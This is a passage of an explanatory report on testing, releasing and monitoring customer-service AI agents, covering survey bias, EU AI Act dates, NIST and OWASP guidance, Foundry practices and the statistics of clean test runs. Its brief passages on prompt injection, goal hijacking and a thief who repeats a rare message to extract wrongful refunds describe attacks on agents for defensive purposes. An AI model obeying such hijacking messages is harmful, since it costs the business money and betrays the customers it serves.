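1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61

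Nor is the figure an argument against testing, since it includes no companies that release without it.

Many companies can't say how well their agents work. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% of IT professionals in one survey used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. In a survey for *AlphaEval* (2026), seven of 27 companies that make AI products had no explicit criteria for evaluating them. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people for its *State of Agent Engineering*, and 32% named quality as a top barrier.

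### Who answers a survey

Respondents to these surveys volunteered, and most already had ties to the organisers. Pan and colleagues recruited through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and their professional networks. The 27 companies in the *AlphaEval* survey were all linked to one start-up accelerator, which had invited 50 companies.

The mix of respondents can change a headline figure a great deal. In McKinsey's annual survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% of those from smaller ones. If *w* is the share of respondents from large organisations,

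overall figure = 0.40*w* + 0.22(1 − *w*)

A survey's result would rise from 24% to 38% if the share of respondents from large organisations rose from 10% to 90%, even if no company changed what it does.

A margin of error covers only chance variation from random sampling, not this kind of bias. That variation alone can be large. All of the questions in Pan and colleagues' survey were optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% used human review, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. More answers would narrow the margin but would not make the respondents more typical.

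Studying only deployed agents also leaves out projects that failed, so it can't show whether a step limit helps agents succeed. If 68% of abandoned agents also stopped within ten steps, the limit would have made no difference to which projects survived. Research prototypes in the same survey ran for many more steps, which suggests that teams tighten the limit on the way to production, but not that doing so makes agents succeed. Pan and colleagues advise treating their results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

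### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of these practices are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some of them compulsory. Its strictest duties don't apply yet. Those duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank's assistant that assesses loan applicants would be high-risk, but a furniture shop's returns assistant normally would not.

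Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to create a serious risk, the organisation must stop using it and tell the provider.

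An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. Until those are available, "appropriate" accuracy has little agreed meaning for a company deciding how many conversations to test.

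The EU AI Act's requirement that users be able to tell they are talking to a machine was not postponed, and it affects far more chatbots than the rules that were. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* had advised companies to expect.

A company that builds on another company's model can misread its role under the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment affects both "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. A provider can also be a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a loan assistant on Claude or GPT may therefore be the assistant's provider, with the heavier duties, even though it trained no model.

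### Voluntary guidance from NIST and OWASP

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary generative AI profile in July 2024 to accompany its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and weaknesses in information security, and suggests actions to address them. Testing before deployment and disclosing incidents are two of its main themes.

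NIST is also preparing security overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, including one each for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The project's name changed in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". By that month NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so a company launching a chatbot now can't wait for the overlay that would cover it.

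OWASP updated its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026, drawing on what OWASP (2026) describes as thousands of real-world security incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025 and says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it.

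| Who asks | What a company should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots | Make sure people know they are talking to a machine | Law, since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Reach suitable accuracy and robustness; oversee, monitor and keep logs | Law, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products | The same | Law, from 2 August 2028 |
| NIST generative AI profile | Assess twelve risks, test before release, disclose incidents | Voluntary |
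| NIST overlays | Apply security controls suited to the kind of system | Voluntary for companies; in preparation |
| OWASP's two lists | Check for the main risks of language-model applications and of agents | Voluntary |

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A customer may write OWASP's list into a contract, and a company accused of negligence, as Air Canada was, may want to show that it followed recognised advice.

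The agent list is the most relevant to long conversations. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that it covers risks that "have no single-turn equivalent", such as goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the agent's goal. A company can't test for those risks with single messages. However, this is Real Python's description of the list, which is a list of risks rather than a test procedure. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention conversation length, so a company could satisfy its wording with single-message tests and still release an assistant that stops following its instructions by turn 16.

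### A release sequence

A deployer, such as a shop about to launch an agent that can issue refunds, can combine these duties and habits with the test methods described earlier.

1. The shop writes down the outcomes it forbids, as questions with yes-or-no answers. Did the agent refund more than the customer paid? Did it open another customer's record? OWASP's lists can remind it of anything it has missed.
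2. It builds test conversations from real logs, after removing personal details. These should include long conversations, customers who change their minds, and cases that staff or an earlier assistant got wrong.
3. It runs each conversation several times and counts those that succeed every time, as pass^k does. Some runs should change the wording or make a tool fail. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) proposes judging a travel agent in this way, by how many of 1,000 varied bookings would succeed.
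4. It fixes the exact version of the model and stores it with the system prompt, tool definitions and search settings as a single release.
5. It gives the release to its own staff, then to perhaps 2% of customers. Each conversation stays on one version from start to finish.
6. It monitors whole conversations, so that it can see a customer asking the same question three times or an agent contradicting what it said ten turns ago.
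7. Before the launch, it decides which results will make it go back to the previous release.
8. After any change to the model, prompt, tools or documents, it repeats the tests.

Step 2 is hard because the shop can't just replay a log. If the new agent gives a different reply, the customer's next message may no longer fit. The shop can use the log to write instructions for a simulated customer, which shows how the agent's own mistakes build up. Or it can keep the first nine turns as they were and test only the tenth reply, which costs less and is easier to repeat.

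A rollback trigger should be a specific number of failures. Suppose the shop can tolerate ordinary mistakes in 0.5% of conversations and checks all of the first 1,000, where it would expect five failures at that rate. If it rolls back to the old release at 11 or more, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would trigger the rollback by chance only about 1.4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2% would trigger it about 99% of the time. For a forbidden outcome such as a refund to a stranger, one case should be enough. Rolling back doesn't recover the money, so the shop also needs a daily limit on refunds.

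Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break their workflows. Teams can do this only as long as the model's developer keeps the old version available, so pinning a version just postpones the next round of testing.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, points out that changes to a model, prompt or document search can alter failure rates without an obvious code change. A shop that tests its agent only when programmers release code would miss any errors caused by a new returns policy that a colleague uploaded between releases.

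### How Microsoft releases hosted agents

Microsoft published a two-part account of this work in October 2026, based on several customers' systems. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* advises companies to test a new version before any user can reach it, and to release only the exact version they tested. Microsoft says this rule is easy to miss.

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running agents, sends users to the latest version of an agent by default, so a company that uploads a new version for testing may put it in front of customers at once. To prevent this, the company first has to pin the version that customers are using. It can then create the new version, record its number, test it and promote that number. If it looks up the latest version again after testing, it may get one that a colleague created in the meantime.

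In the same account, Microsoft says that splitting traffic between versions "could wait". A company with few users might reasonably skip it. But sending only part of the traffic to a new version limits the damage from faults that testing misses, and most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that test had encountered at least one such fault. A refund agent should probably use split traffic from the start.

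Companies that operate in several countries need separate checks for each region, because the model, tools and settings available may differ. They also have to protect their logs, which contain copies of customers' messages, internal documents and tool results. An employee with access to every log can see data that the agent would refuse to show them.

In November, Microsoft described how to keep testing agents after release. Foundry can score live conversations on whether the agent followed its instructions, chose the right tool and based its reply on the information it had. When a score drops, the company first looks for causes other than the agent. A database may be down, customers may have started asking about something new, or somebody may have changed the judge's instructions, which changes the scores even if the agent behaves as before. If the agent is at fault, the company turns logged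 conversations into tests, has people check the correct answers, and holds some tests back to decide whether a revised agent is good enough to release.

Foundry filters out repetitive conversations when it builds these tests. This makes the set more varied, but it makes unusual requests more common than they are in real traffic. A 5% failure rate on such a set does not mean that 5% of customers had a problem. To estimate the share of customers who did, the company needs a random sample, like the 200 conversations in the airline example.

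Microsoft sells Foundry, and its advice relies on Foundry's features. Several of these were still in preview at the time, so Microsoft did not recommend them for production. A deployer can test one fixed version and release that same version without any of these features, using any supplier that offers fixed versions.

### What 300 clean conversations show

The 3 / *n* rule for failed attacks also works for ordinary test conversations. Suppose the shop runs 300 independent conversations, all different, and finds no forbidden outcome. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − *p*)^300. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For *n* conversations,

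(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A single failure in 300 conversations raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need about 475 conversations in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean conversations is 1.25% rather than 1%.

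If the shop runs 30 conversations ten times each, it has 300 results but only 30 different situations. The limit is 9.5% if failures depend entirely on the situation, because the extra runs add no information, and 1% if failures are random, because every run counts. Models fail in both ways, so in practice the limit is somewhere in between. The shop can use repeated runs to measure how consistent the agent is, but it needs a wider range of conversations to learn much about how the agent will handle the next customer.

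The formula also works only if future conversations resemble the test conversations, and attackers deliberately send messages that differ from ordinary ones. Suppose the agent gives a wrongful refund in response to one unusual kind of message, which makes up 0.01% of ordinary traffic. The shop would probably see no failures in 3,000 tests. But a thief who finds that kind of message can send it every time, so the agent could fail in close to 100% of the thief's conversations.

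Ordinary customers' requests also change. Suppose the agent mishandles 5% of conversations about damaged deliveries, which make up 0.5% of traffic. That adds 0.025 percentage points to the failure rate, and 300 random tests would include only one or two such conversations. If a new courier damages more parcels and these conversations rise to 30% of traffic, they cause failures in 1.5% of all conversations, 60 times the earlier rate, although the agent has not changed. Monitoring can detect this shift, which a test before release could not have predicted.

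### When testing costs more than the failures

All this takes time, and the company loses the work the tool would have saved in the meantime. Suppose a tool drafts replies for 40 employees, who read every draft before sending it, and saves each of them ten minutes a day. With six weeks of extra testing, the company would lose 200 hours of saved work. Suppose also that the employees handle 800 drafts a day, and 5% of these contain a mistake that takes a minute to correct. If the testing halved the mistakes, it would save 20 minutes a day, and the company would need 600 working days to make up for the delay. It would do better to release the tool and improve it from the employees' corrections, provided they really do read the drafts.

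The example is a good argument against using one process for every product, but it doesn't apply to an agent that sends refunds by itself. Microsoft writes that a company with a single agent for one team can start simply and add practices as the agent's users and sensitive data increase. Microsoft benefits when customers start quickly, but the advice is sensible. Many companies already work this way. In VentureBeat's survey, respondents who allowed changes without human approval did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

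A company can use the stakes to decide how much testing it needs:

tolerable failure rate = acceptable loss / (conversations × cost of one failure)

Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations a month in each of three uses, and accepts a monthly loss of $2,000 from each.

| Use | Cost of one failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean test conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that staff check | $1 | 20% | 15 |
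| Answers about delivery | $10 | 2% | 150 |
| Refunds without approval | $200 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The shop can test the drafting tool in an afternoon. The formula works only for losses the shop can price and absorb. For some outcomes, such as exposing customers' addresses, the shop may accept no failures, and no number of clean conversations can prove a failure rate of zero. In that case, it has to remove the agent's access to the data. The shop also has to repeat the calculation whenever the agent gains a new power. If staff later allow the drafting tool to send refunds by itself, it needs 3,000 clean conversations instead of 15.
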